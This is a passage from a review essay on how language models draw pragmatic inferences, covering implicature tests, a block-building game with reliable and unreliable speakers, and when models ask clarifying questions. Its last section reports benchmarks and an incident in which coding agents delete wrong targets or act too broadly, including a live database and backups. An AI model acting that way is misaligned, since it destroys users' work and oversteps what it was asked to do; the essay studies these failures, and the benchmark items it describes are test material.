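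Korde and Resnik then restricted the output to a single true-or-false field. GPT-4o scored 80% when the field was named "answer_is_yes" and 70% when it was named "implicature_value". The name doesn't change what the speaker meant, but "implicature_value" is unclear, since "true" might mean that the answer is yes or that the reply implies something. Part of the drop may therefore reflect confusion about the task.

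Strong models were fairly stable once the instruction was clear. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both averaged 86% over the six revised prompts, with standard deviations of less than one point for GPT-4 and 1.6 points for Claude. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 61%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. The answer key is also a source of error. In one item, someone asks whether a family has found another school for the children and is told "We're still shopping around." The official answer is yes, but most people would surely take the reply to mean no.

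Other results also held up when the format changed. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), people and a language model rated sentences containing "even" or "only". People's ratings averaged 2.1 for "even" and 4.3 for "only", while the model's averaged 1.4 and 5.0. Both still rated "only" higher when the scale ran vertically or its labels were reversed. The model's ratings were more extreme than people's, much as models' guesses in the Wavelength game were too concentrated.

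### Judging and producing

In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Judith Sieker and Sina Zarrieß used the same items to test whether models could recognise appropriate language and whether they could produce it.

In the first setting, the model was given German questions about politics that contain a false assumption. It had to either challenge the assumption or judge whether somebody else's answer accepted it. In the second, the model either chose the word that suited a short story ("the" or "a", "both" or "all") or judged a finished sentence. For example, "a sun" is odd when there is only one. In the third, which tested logical deduction, the model either supplied a colour that made a conclusion follow or judged whether a given conclusion did.

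The table shows averages calculated from the published scores. The first setting used two sets of questions.

| Setting | Models | Judging | Random judging | Producing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False assumptions: scenarios | 3 | 52% | 33% | 34% |
| False assumptions: claims | 3 | 48% | 33% | 23% |
| Choice of "the" or "a", "both" or "all" | 14 | 84% | 50% | 68% |
| Deduction | 14 | 45% | 50% | 36% |

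Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that models' abilities to judge answers and to produce them are only weakly aligned. But some of the gaps between the two scores are misleading. When judging political answers, the model was told what the false assumption was, whereas the model producing an answer had to spot it. On deduction, Llama-8B scored 51% as a judge and 3% as a producer, but guessing would score 50% at judging and much less at producing, which meant naming a colour. Several models also answered in formats that the researchers couldn't score. Only GPT-5, with 100% in both roles, clearly judged deductions better than chance.

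The choice between small words such as "a" and "the" is a fairer comparison, because judging and producing both have two possible answers. Ten of the 14 models were better at judging. Many chose "a" even where the story required "the". Sieker and Zarrieß suggest, following earlier work, that models may be copying an "a" from the preceding sentence. That would be a learned default, and it appears in production even when the same model can recognise the mistake.

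The gap ran the other way in the strongest models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it isn't a general feature of language models. Both always chose the right word, but GPT-5 judged only 86% of the sentences correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 82%.

Sieker and Zarrieß also checked whether models that judged an item correctly produced a good answer to it. On the political scenarios, GPT-4o challenged the assumption in 97% of the items it judged correctly and 3% of the others, while for Llama-8B the figures were 6% and 22%. Multiple-choice scores therefore do not reliably predict what a weaker model will do. Bila and colleagues also found a gap in the block game between the confidence that models expressed and what they built.

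### An inference from saying too much

People can draw inferences when a speaker says too little, as with the missing colour, and also when a speaker says too much. Suppose a friend tells you that Mary went to a restaurant and adds, "She ate there!" You had already assumed that, so you may conclude that Mary doesn't usually eat when she goes to restaurants. Linguists call this an atypicality inference.

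Kurch and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models fail to derive atypicality inferences in a human-like manner*, found that models didn't draw these inferences without examples in the prompt. Some seemed to succeed with examples, but further checks traced this to shallow pattern matching. According to *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026), the models had particular trouble with the norm that speakers should avoid redundant remarks. A model may have the information that people eat in restaurants and still not treat it as odd when a speaker mentions it.

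This is useful to weigh against the high scores on irony and indirect requests, because redundant remarks have few words that give the answer away. But people don't always draw the inference either. Those with stronger reasoning abilities draw it more often, and some remarks prompt it more than others. Current models might do much better than those tested in 2024, but newer evidence is scarce. *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, from November 2026, still cites the 2024 result.

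### Explaining pragmatics to the model

If models sometimes have the necessary knowledge but don't use it, a reminder might help. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino gave six models a short summary of Grice's theory or of relevance theory and told them to reason accordingly. They tested the models on 520 stories from the materials by Hu and colleagues, covering irony, metaphor, indirect requests, broken maxims and polite lies. The prompts contained no worked examples.

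The table compares the Gricean summary with three other prompts.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 84.2% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Think step by step | 87.7% | 77.5% | 59.2% |
| Name Grice's theory | 90.2% | 79.6% | 63.5% |
| Summarise Grice's theory | 94.0% | 87.7% | 65.6% |

Phi-4 gained the most over the better of the first two prompts, at 9.6 percentage points. GPT-4o improved most on irony, from 69% when it gave only an answer to 92% with the summary, though it had already reached 86% by thinking step by step.

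Sato and colleagues suggest that the summaries activated knowledge the models already had. To test other explanations, they told models to reason using unrelated theories, such as graph theory, or invented ones, such as a theory that anything said within 50 centimetres of the listener is a command. None of these control prompts did better than the best real summary for any model. But merely naming the invented distance theory brought GPT-4o to 90.0%, almost exactly its score when given only the name of Grice's theory, so the benefit of the name alone is probably not specific to Grice.

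There is a good case that the summary revealed an ability the model already had, since it contains no facts about the stories and no answers. To understand a remark comparing investors to squirrels collecting nuts, the model must already know what squirrels do with nuts and connect that with saving for the future. The linguist Roni Katzir has argued that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so its failures are failures of competence. GPT-4o's improvement is hard to reconcile with that view, because the same network got many more stories right after its instructions changed.

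But the summary also included a hint that when a remark seems to break a maxim, the speaker probably means something other than the literal words. Noticing this without being told is much of what the stories are supposed to test. The hint may also have steered models away from the literal option, which is usually wrong in these stories. The invented theories included no such hint.

Most plausibly, the models could already do most of the reasoning but didn't reliably start it. This fits the training results of Park and colleagues, who trained a model to do by default the reasoning it had first done only when prompted. An ability that needs a page of theory in the prompt is real but not robustly internalised. The gain was also small for Llama-3.1-8B, which may have lacked some of the reasoning ability itself.

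The same method would be worth trying on redundant remarks. Under Grice's first maxim, speakers should avoid saying too much, and models seemed to neglect this norm. If a model judged "She ate there!" odd after being given a summary of the theory, but not after an equally long control text, then it probably already knew enough about restaurants but had not been applying the norm.

### People's answers also depend on the task

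Defenders of the models can reply that people's answers also change with the task, but we don't conclude that people lack pragmatic competence. People take "some" more literally when they are busy with another task. Sieker and Zarrieß cite a study of more than 100,000 young children in which understanding generally developed before speaking. If a child can understand a word before using it, a gap between judging and producing can't by itself show that a model lacks real ability.

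This is a strong argument against treating every change in score as a failure. It also supports testing people and models under similar conditions. Kang's prompt, for instance, included an explanation of what an implicature is, which is more help than most human participants get.

This argument is less convincing when the change is unrelated to the speaker or the effort of the task. A busy listener has less attention for the speaker's reasons and so answers more literally. There is no comparable reason why an opening line about being a helpful writing assistant should make Qwen2-7B distinguish between "some" and "warm". Its answers probably depended on something other than the meaning of the words, such as the position of the options.

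People's judgements also keep some structure when they draw more or fewer inferences overall. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* describes the differences between words as a robust finding in people. A fair test would give people and a current model the same word pairs in several formats, with the order of the options balanced. If the model drew the inference much more often from "some" than from "warm" in every format, it would matter much less that its overall rate varied between formats.

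## Can a model drop the inference and ask when a speaker proves unreliable?

A listener has reason to abandon an inference when a speaker's omissions keep misleading them, but not when only the question format changes. With such a speaker in the block game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became less certain of their structures, while Claude Opus 4.5's certainty hardly changed. When the models could pay to ask a clarifying question instead, none of them clearly asked the unreliable speaker more often than the reliable one. Bila and colleagues conclude that models detect unreliability but don't act on it. That describes GPT-5.1 fairly well, but the other two models may have different problems.

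### A speaker who leaves out the wrong things

"Literal Lisa" leaves out a colour or a number in 12 of her 20 instructions, as often as Pia does. Her instructions are always true of the structure she wants, but the usual inference from context gives the right structure for only 4 of those 12. In one sample of feedback, a model that placed two purple blocks beside a purple stack is corrected because the blocks should have been green.

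The four predictable omissions are there to make Lisa seem merely careless. Mayn reports that in an early version for human players, her omissions were always misleading, and some players decided she was being uncooperative.

A sensible builder would still build much the same structures for Lisa as for Pia. When Lisa omits a colour, the last colour is still the best single guess. When she omits a height, the height implied by context is right on two instructions out of six, and on the other four the stack is one block taller or shorter. If those four split evenly, all three heights are equally likely, and the builder gains nothing by guessing a different one.

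The builder's confidence should change only for incomplete instructions. A builder who also doubted Lisa's complete instructions would be treating her as generally untrustworthy, although what she literally says is reliable.

### Structures and certainty ratings

The table shows how the three models responded over 30 sessions each. The ratings, on a scale from 1 to 4, are calculated from the published regression, so the gaps between them may differ slightly from the reported ones.

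| Model | Contextual reading, Pia | Contextual reading, Lisa | Rating when incomplete, Pia | Rating when incomplete, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 3.36 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 2.92 | 2.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 3.35 | 3.25 |

Bila and colleagues report that confidence ratings for incomplete instructions were lower with Lisa, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. For complete instructions, no model's ratings differed between the speakers, and all ratings stayed above 3.8. Lisa's misleading omissions therefore didn't make the models doubt everything she wrote.

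These drops are small compared with the change in the speaker's reliability. The contextual reading is always right with Pia and right a third of the time with Lisa, yet even GPT-5.1's drop was only a fifth of the scale's range. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the averages include early answers, and a model has no evidence that Lisa is unreliable until her omissions have misled it a few times.

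GPT-5.1 and Gemini also began to build other structures for Lisa. Bila and colleagues describe this as guessing or randomising, and compare it with people who do the same. It probably didn't produce more correct structures, although it looks like adaptation. Claude sensibly kept building according to the contextual reading, but was wrong to remain almost as certain as before.

The pattern suggests that the models separate what Lisa said from what they inferred, as Bila and colleagues argue. But a model may simply learn that instructions without a colour or number have recently led to negative feedback, and lower its rating for the next one. It could do this without any idea that Lisa forgets what her reader can't see.

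This is hard to rule out because the design puts all of one speaker's instructions before any of the other's. A model that tracked only its recent errors would become less certain during Lisa's half and recover during Pia's. If the speakers took turns, such a model would rate them similarly, while a model that tracked the speaker would still rate Pia as more trustworthy.

Gemini's behaviour after a change of speaker fits the simpler explanation better than GPT-5.1's does. When Pia replaced Lisa, GPT-5.1 quickly went back to confident interpretations based on context. Gemini never fully did, although a message announced the new speaker and Pia's omissions never misled it.

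At the end of each session, the models compared the two speakers' styles. They all described Pia as easier to follow and Lisa as leaving out more information, although the two had left out exactly the same amount. Gemini called Pia's instructions "more complete", and GPT-5.1 called them "more explicit".

This mistake is understandable, because an omission that causes no trouble is easy to overlook, and "complete" might loosely mean that an instruction contained enough to work with. But it would lead to the wrong remedy. Lisa needs to notice when her reader can't infer what she has left out, rather than say more in general.

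Claude came closest to this diagnosis, writing that Lisa had sometimes relied on it to work out a missing colour or height and that this had caused a few errors. Yet its ratings had changed the least. A model can therefore describe a speaker's fault reasonably well afterwards without having adjusted to it at the time, though Claude may have identified the fault only when asked.

### How people adjust to a speaker

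Partner adaptation means changing how one interprets a particular speaker after feedback on earlier exchanges with them. Listeners who hear "the big" typically look towards a big object that has a smaller counterpart, such as the larger of two glasses. Mayn reports that Ryskin, Kurumada and Brown-Schmidt (2019) found that listeners stop inferring this contrast after enough exposure to a speaker who uses such adjectives when there is none. Pogue, Kurumada and Tanenhaus found that people generalise from a single pair of adjectives to new ones, and do so separately for each speaker.

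The 80 people who played the block game mostly kept building the contextual structure for Lisa. Their confidence fell over the course of her instructions and rose over the course of Pia's, while their ratings for complete instructions stayed the same. Bila and colleagues found that the difference between Lisa's complete and incomplete instructions was larger in people than in any model.

People also carried some mistrust from one speaker to the next. Bila and colleagues call Gemini's strong carry-over atypical of people, but Mayn found a weaker version across the whole group. She suggests that players don't consider other readings of an instruction until missing one leads them to a mistake, and that they then question the second speaker's instructions too. Gemini's carry-over may therefore be an exaggerated form of a human tendency.

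In *Listeners Adapt to Speakers’ Pragmatic Competence*, Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues tested whether 96 people would adapt to a speaker in a picture-matching game. One simulated speaker always chose the most helpful message, while the other chose a true message at random, so an ambiguous message from the second speaker referred to the less expected picture a third of the time. After every choice, players learned which picture the speaker had meant.

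The results were much the same as in the block game. Players generally chose the expected picture for both speakers, but their confidence grew with the helpful speaker and fell with the random one. Neither effect appeared when the message was unambiguous.

Mayn models this learning with λ, a weight from the Rational Speech Act account that represents how much the listener trusts the speaker to choose messages carefully. After each trial, the listener multiplies their belief in each value of λ by the probability of the outcome under that value. In the picture game, the probability is 2 / (3 − λ) for the expected picture and (1 − λ) / (3 − λ) for its rival.

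Suppose a listener initially considers every value of λ from 0 to 1 equally likely, so average trust is 0.50. If the speaker meant the expected picture, average trust rises to about 0.53. If the speaker meant the rival, it falls to about 0.36. One failure therefore changes average trust roughly four times as much as one success, and a few misleading messages are enough to cause considerable doubt.

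People don't seem to reason about the speaker as well as this might suggest. Players' confidence rose after they correctly resolved an ambiguous message, even though the speaker had only one true message available for that picture and so had shown no particular skill. Mayn infers that players learned more from the success of their own interpretations than from the speaker's choices. If so, a model that tracks its own recent errors is doing something similar.

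Some people didn't adapt at all. Mayn fitted the model to only 72 of 97 players. The excluded players included some who had switched erratically between the two possible pictures and some who had given nearly the same answer throughout. Among the 72 players included, 37 were best described by moderate initial trust and no carry-over between speakers, while others carried over a lot.

Each model therefore behaves like some of the people tested. GPT-5.1 resembles a typical player who adapts, Gemini one who generalises strongly, and Claude one who never changes their answer. Because some people don't adapt either, Claude's unchanging answers are weak evidence that it lacks pragmatic competence. However, Claude behaved this way on average over 30 sessions, while only a minority of people didn't adapt.

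People can also drop an inference completely when they know enough about the speaker. In another of Mayn's experiments, players learned in advance that a simple computer program picked true messages at random. At least 65% divided their ratings evenly between the two possible pictures. This went too far, since the expected picture was still twice as likely as the other. Telling a model how Lisa writes would be a useful comparison. If its confidence then dropped sharply, its earlier failure would have been in learning about her rather than in using what it knew.

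### When is a question worth its price?

In their second experiment, Bila and colleagues replaced the ratings with points and turned the game into an interactive benchmark called Build What I Mean. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5. The model may ask one question per instruction, and GPT-4o-mini answers it briefly. The prompt includes the scoring rules but not which speaker is reliable.

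Suppose a builder thinks its best guess has a probability p of being right and can place the blocks without error. Guessing is then worth, on average,

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

A question with a correct answer is worth 10 − 5 = 5 points. Guessing and asking are worth the same when 20p − 10 = 5, which gives p = 0.75. The builder should guess when it is more than 75% confident and ask when it is less confident.

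Asking earns 5 points with either speaker. Guessing earns 10 with Pia, because the contextual reading is always right, but loses about 3.3 on average with Lisa, because the reading is right a third of the time. Over 12 incomplete instructions, always asking scores 100 points more than always guessing with Lisa and 60 fewer with Pia.

A builder could learn this without losing many points. It could trust both speakers at first, then start asking Lisa questions after two misleading omissions. Each wrong structure scores 15 points lower than asking would have, so the two mistakes would put the builder 30 points behind.

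Whitten and colleagues reach the same 75% threshold and also consider unreliable answers. In general, asking is worthwhile when p is below the probability of a correct answer minus 0.25. They found that the model answering the questions knew only the target structure's coordinates and gave wrong answers to 23% of vague questions such as "How many blocks should be in the stack?" At that rate, the threshold falls to 52%, and asking Lisa would still be worthwhile.

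### What the models asked and scored

The table gives the average number of questions in each speaker's half of the session and the accuracy across both halves. The net scores are calculated from these published figures. The last three rows show what a builder who never misplaced a block would score with different strategies if it received correct answers to its questions.

| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Net score per 40 instructions |
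|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| Never asks, uses the contextual reading | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Asks about every omission | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| Knows both speakers, asks only Lisa | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

Gemini was more accurate than GPT-5.1 but scored lower, because it lost almost 119 points by asking questions. Claude had the highest accuracy and the highest score. All three scored below even the flawless builder who never asks, so the scores depend on more than whether a model guesses or asks.

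Gemini lost more points to wrong structures than to unnecessary questions. It lost roughly 60 points by asking Pia about everything, and about 115 more by building nearly six wrong structures per session, even though it had asked about practically every omission. In the rating experiment it had got more than 95% of complete instructions right, which would mean at most two errors in 40.

One possible explanation is that some of the answers were wrong. Bila and colleagues describe the answers as consistently correct, but Whitten and colleagues found many errors in the public version of the benchmark. Gemini may also have made more mistakes placing blocks during longer exchanges. Neither problem would show that Gemini had misunderstood the speaker.

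The total score depends little on partner adaptation, as the system built by Whitten and colleagues shows. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, with ordinary code to place the blocks and a fixed rule for deciding when to ask. Its score works out at about 237 points per 40 instructions, and its accuracy implies about 24 questions, one for every omission by either speaker. The system outscored all three frontier models without distinguishing between Pia and Lisa. The difference between how many questions a model asks Pia and how many it asks Lisa is therefore a better measure of adaptation than the score.

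That difference is hard to estimate because the experiment was small. Bila and colleagues counted 168 questions in total, and the table's averages add up to 42 per session across the three models, which implies only four sessions per model. GPT-5.1 asked one question in all of them.

Four sessions contain 48 incomplete instructions from each speaker. GPT-5.1's failure to ask and Gemini's constant asking are so extreme that more sessions probably wouldn't change their results much. Claude's result is less clear because it asked Lisa 38 questions and Pia 34, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

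People also performed less well than it first appears. In the block game for people, 40 of the 80 players asked at least one question, and those 40 asked Lisa 297 questions and Pia 220. That is a question for 62% of Lisa's incomplete instructions and 46% of Pia's. Claude's figures were about 79% and 71%. Four sessions are too few to rule out that Claude adapts as much as those players did.

Half the players never asked anything, and those who did also questioned Pia often. People had no points at stake and knew that nobody would answer, so they asked more to express doubt than to get information. They still questioned Lisa more than Pia, which is good evidence that they noticed the difference between the speakers. It doesn't show how well they would have weighed the drawbacks of asking against the benefits.

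### Do the models know when to ask?

Bila and colleagues interpret the two experiments together as showing a dissociation between judgement and action. They describe Gemini and Claude as "partner-blind" when asking questions, and GPT-5.1 as averse to questions. More broadly, they argue persuasively that a model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

GPT-5.1 shows the dissociation most clearly. It never asked Lisa anything, so her omissions kept leading it to build the wrong structures, which is the same kind of feedback that lowered its ratings in the first experiment. By Lisa's later instructions, it had ample evidence that guessing was a poor choice, but it still didn't ask. This lost it around 100 points per session compared with a builder who asked only her.

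It is less clear that the other two models' actions were inconsistent with their judgements. Suppose the rating scale runs in equal steps from 1 (0% confidence) to 4 (100%). GPT-5.1's average ratings then correspond to 79% with Pia, above the 75% threshold for guessing, and 58% with Lisa, below it, so it should have guessed with Pia and asked Lisa. Gemini's correspond to 64% and 54%, both below the threshold. On those figures, Gemini was right to ask both speakers, and its mistake was that its ratings with Pia were too low.

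Claude's ratings correspond to 78% and 75%, so it would be nearly indifferent between guessing and asking in both cases. The conversion is crude, since a model might well use a rating of 3 to mean 90%. The Pia averages also include sessions in which Lisa came first. But the conversion shows that a model can fail in the second experiment because its confidence is wrong, even if it acts consistently on that confidence.

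Asking early also changes the feedback a model gets. If it asks Lisa about her first omission, it gets the right colour and builds correctly, so it never sees a misleading omission lead to a wrong structure. It could still learn by comparing her answer with the colour it would have chosen, and it could stop asking Pia after several of her answers had matched its expectations. But it would have to keep track of guesses it never acted on, whereas in the rating experiment the feedback showed directly that it had been wrong.

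The experiments also used separate sessions, so they don't show how confident a model was when it decided whether to ask. Asking for a percentage before each decision would help, though the request might make the model more cautious. Reported confidence can also be misleading. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that, for Gemma 3 on one set of factual questions, a measure of stated confidence differed strongly between questions the model chose to answer and ones it declined, but hardly at all between right and wrong answers.

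### Habits of answering and asking

GPT-5.1's reluctance to ask may have little to do with understanding speakers. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models ordinary exam questions and let them decline to answer. A correct answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and the penalty for a wrong answer varied from 0.1 to 100 points. With a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident.

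The models almost never declined to answer, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was severe. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67%, but only about a quarter of its decisions to answer or decline were consistent with its reported confidence. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Scores improved considerably when the researchers made the decisions for the models, using the confidence the models had already reported.

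These exam questions don't require a model to interpret a careless speaker, but the same gap between confidence and action appears. This suggests that GPT-5.1's behaviour in the block game could be part of a general habit of answering. Wang and colleagues suspect that training methods and leaderboards encourage this habit.

Post-training could easily produce different habits in different assistants. An assistant would learn to guess if the people or models rating its answers preferred an immediate attempt, and to ask if they rewarded checking. This would explain the contrast between GPT-5.1 and Gemini, but it remains speculation because Bila and colleagues didn't test earlier versions of these models.

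The habit isn't completely rigid. In a pilot where asking carried no penalty, models asked about almost every omission, so the penalty evidently influenced them. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini, a relative of GPT-5.1, also asked questions selectively. The model saw three coloured grids and a human description of one of them, with instructions to ask for clarification when uncertain.

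GPT-5-mini asked for clarification on 6% of the easiest items and 17% of the others. When it had to answer without asking, it got 91% of all items right but only 71% of those it later asked about, so it tended to ask where it was more likely to be wrong. Explicit permission to ask may therefore bring out an ability that a list of prices doesn't, although these were single descriptions and the model had no chance to learn about a speaker.

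Asking often isn't by itself a sign of competence. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger open model in the same study, asked questions on roughly a quarter of both the easy and the hard items, but only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task, and human answers didn't improve its accuracy. In the block game, by contrast, all but four of the 168 questions concerned the missing colour or number, so Gemini and Claude could identify the missing information, even if they misjudged whether they needed to ask for it.

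Varying the number of points deducted for a question would show whether a model weighs the deduction against the benefit of asking or follows a habit. Asking Lisa is worthwhile until the deduction reaches about 13 points, while asking Pia, who is known to be reliable, is never worthwhile. A model that accounts for each speaker's reliability should therefore keep asking Lisa at 10 points, stop at 15, and not ask Pia at either level. A model that switched from asking both to asking neither would be responding to the deduction regardless of who was speaking.

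Bila and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed, explicit penalty for asking is artificial. In ordinary work, a question might delay a job by a few seconds or overnight, and nobody announces the penalty for a wrong guess. Asking Pia to confirm a colour could be sensible if the blocks were expensive to move, and an assistant trained for such work might reasonably be just as cautious in the game. That caution is a mistake under the game's stated scores, but the scores don't show that it would be a mistake elsewhere.

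## What happens when agents fill gaps in real tasks?

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent, "Delete the old branch." A branch is a separate copy of a program's code that someone can work on without affecting the main version. In this project, "the old branch" could mean the one nobody has touched for a year, the one the team finished with last week, or the one with "old" in its name. The developer may want to delete only the copy on their own computer or also the shared copy that colleagues use, so the instruction has six possible readings.

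An agent can rule out some branches by looking through the project. If the untouched branch contains a colleague's unfinished work, for instance, the developer probably didn't mean that one. But if two branches still fit the request equally well, only the developer knows which one to delete.

A wrong guess in a real task could destroy someone's work. If a wrong structure in the block game lost 1,000 points instead of 10, the break-even confidence for guessing would rise from 75% to about 99.5%. An agent could therefore be very good at inferring what people usually mean and still guess far too often. In tests on realistic tasks, agents do guess too often, and hints about possible damage barely change how often they act.

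### Acting on the wrong target

In 2026, a coding agent working on a task in PocketOS's staging environment (a test copy of the live system) reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name underspecified instructions as a core cause of such incidents.

Ji and colleagues' benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of software operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts. They based each family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, 2,208 in all, changing only the wording. The versions vary in how clearly they state the action, how clearly they identify the target, and whether they place the task in a contained area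 or on a shared or live system. At the vaguest target level, the instruction says something like "the old one" when several objects fit.

The agents ran without anyone approving their commands, and a program compared the system before and after each run. A run counts as a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing else. It has a wrong target if the agent acted on an object the user didn't intend, and excessive scope if the action was broader or more destructive than necessary. Many runs had both faults. The table shows each outcome as a share of all runs.

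| Agent software and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Excessive scope | Either fault | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
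| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

All five configurations overstepped more often than they succeeded safely. Of the runs in which the agent acted, between 55.8% and 67.8% had at least one fault. Because DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked, it had the most faults but also the most safe successes, so a test that counted only successes would rank it first.

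Agents did worst when the instruction left the target unclear. When it named a unique target, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes. At the vaguest level this fell to 8.6%, and 75.1% of those runs hit a wrong target. The agents typically picked a plausible object from what they could see and didn't check. Vagueness about the action mattered less, reducing safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. This is presumably because an agent that knows which object the user means can often work out what to do with it.

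Some of the overreach has little to do with interpretation, though. Even when the target was unique, 31.4% of the runs in which an agent acted had excessive scope. The rates were highest, at 60% and 77%, in the two groups of tasks that involve running systems, where one setting can affect many services. Rates in the other seven groups ranged from 14% to 38%.

### Why mentioning danger changed so little

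Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction placed the task in a contained area and in 64.0% when it placed the task on a shared or live system. They were also no more careful on shared or live systems, where 43.0% of the runs in which they acted were safe successes, compared with 42.4% in contained areas.

Agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer. In Ji and colleagues' explanation, an agent that can see four branches has an obvious question to ask. A mention of the live system signals danger but leaves no information missing, so it prompts no question. On this account, the agents responded to missing information without weighing it against the consequences of a mistake. A person told to delete "the old one" would be more likely to ask which one was meant if the system was live.

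The result may understate the agents' caution. The versions with vaguer actions also hinted that the system was live, and agents acted less often on those (58.5% of runs at the vaguest level, compared with 72.3% at the clearest). Because only the wording changed, an agent that inspected the system would have found the same thing whether or not the instruction described it as live. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are also small models, so stronger ones might respond differently.

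### The software around the model

Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in its developer's own harness, Codex, as in another harness, OpenCode. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, assembles the information it sees and runs its commands. Ji and colleagues suspect that models ask more when the harness includes an explicit tool for asking.

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of five models and four harnesses. They adapted 48 practical tasks, such as scheduling meetings and setting file permissions, and wrote six incomplete versions of each, with the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. Running each combination three times gave 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agent's questions, and a run succeeded if the agent completed the intended task without breaking any of the intended constraints.

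| Version of the request | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

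The zero in the last row is weak evidence of bad judgement, because the evaluation held agents to constraints they had not been given. In one scheduling task, the complete request forbids the agent to open protected profiles. The version without constraints omits this rule and invites the agent to use any "readiness or validation material" that seems useful, so an agent that does so fails.

The scores for missing goals have a similar problem. One request includes an input file but no instruction for what to do with it. The intended task is to count the file's lines, which an agent couldn't infer from the request however good its pragmatic skills were. The sensible response is to ask, but if the agent stops to ask, the run counts as incomplete.

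Huang and colleagues therefore estimated how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average result on the complete request. Success with a missing goal rose from 12.5% to 36.6%, so agents must have asked in at least 24% of those runs. With missing constraints, success rose only to 3.2%. Agents seem to notice fairly often that they don't know what to produce, but rarely that they may be about to do something the user would forbid. A request that leaves out a prohibition or a mention of danger doesn't look incomplete. *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (Chen, Zi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related risk, which is that safety training can miss harm that a request only implies.

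The choice of harness affected how often agents asked. Averaged over the incomplete versions, they asked in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. Its effect on success depended on the model. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success on incomplete requests by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best on complete requests but came fourth and fifth out of five on incomplete ones.

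How often an agent asks is therefore poor evidence of what its model has internalised, unless the comparison keeps the harness the same.

### Answering a different question

A deep research agent searches the web repeatedly and writes a long report with citations. A wrong guess about the request destroys nothing, but the user may read many pages before noticing that the report answers a different question.

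*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts with questions that three junior researchers asked one of these agents over two weeks. The researchers reworded 203 questions after an unsatisfactory answer, and in 176 of these the final wording included information missing from the first. They had usually left out the scope (such as a period or population), a technical term, or a preference about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks and gave the altered questions to three agents.

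They sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no awareness that anything was missing. The table gives the range across the three benchmarks when all these details were missing.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
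| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

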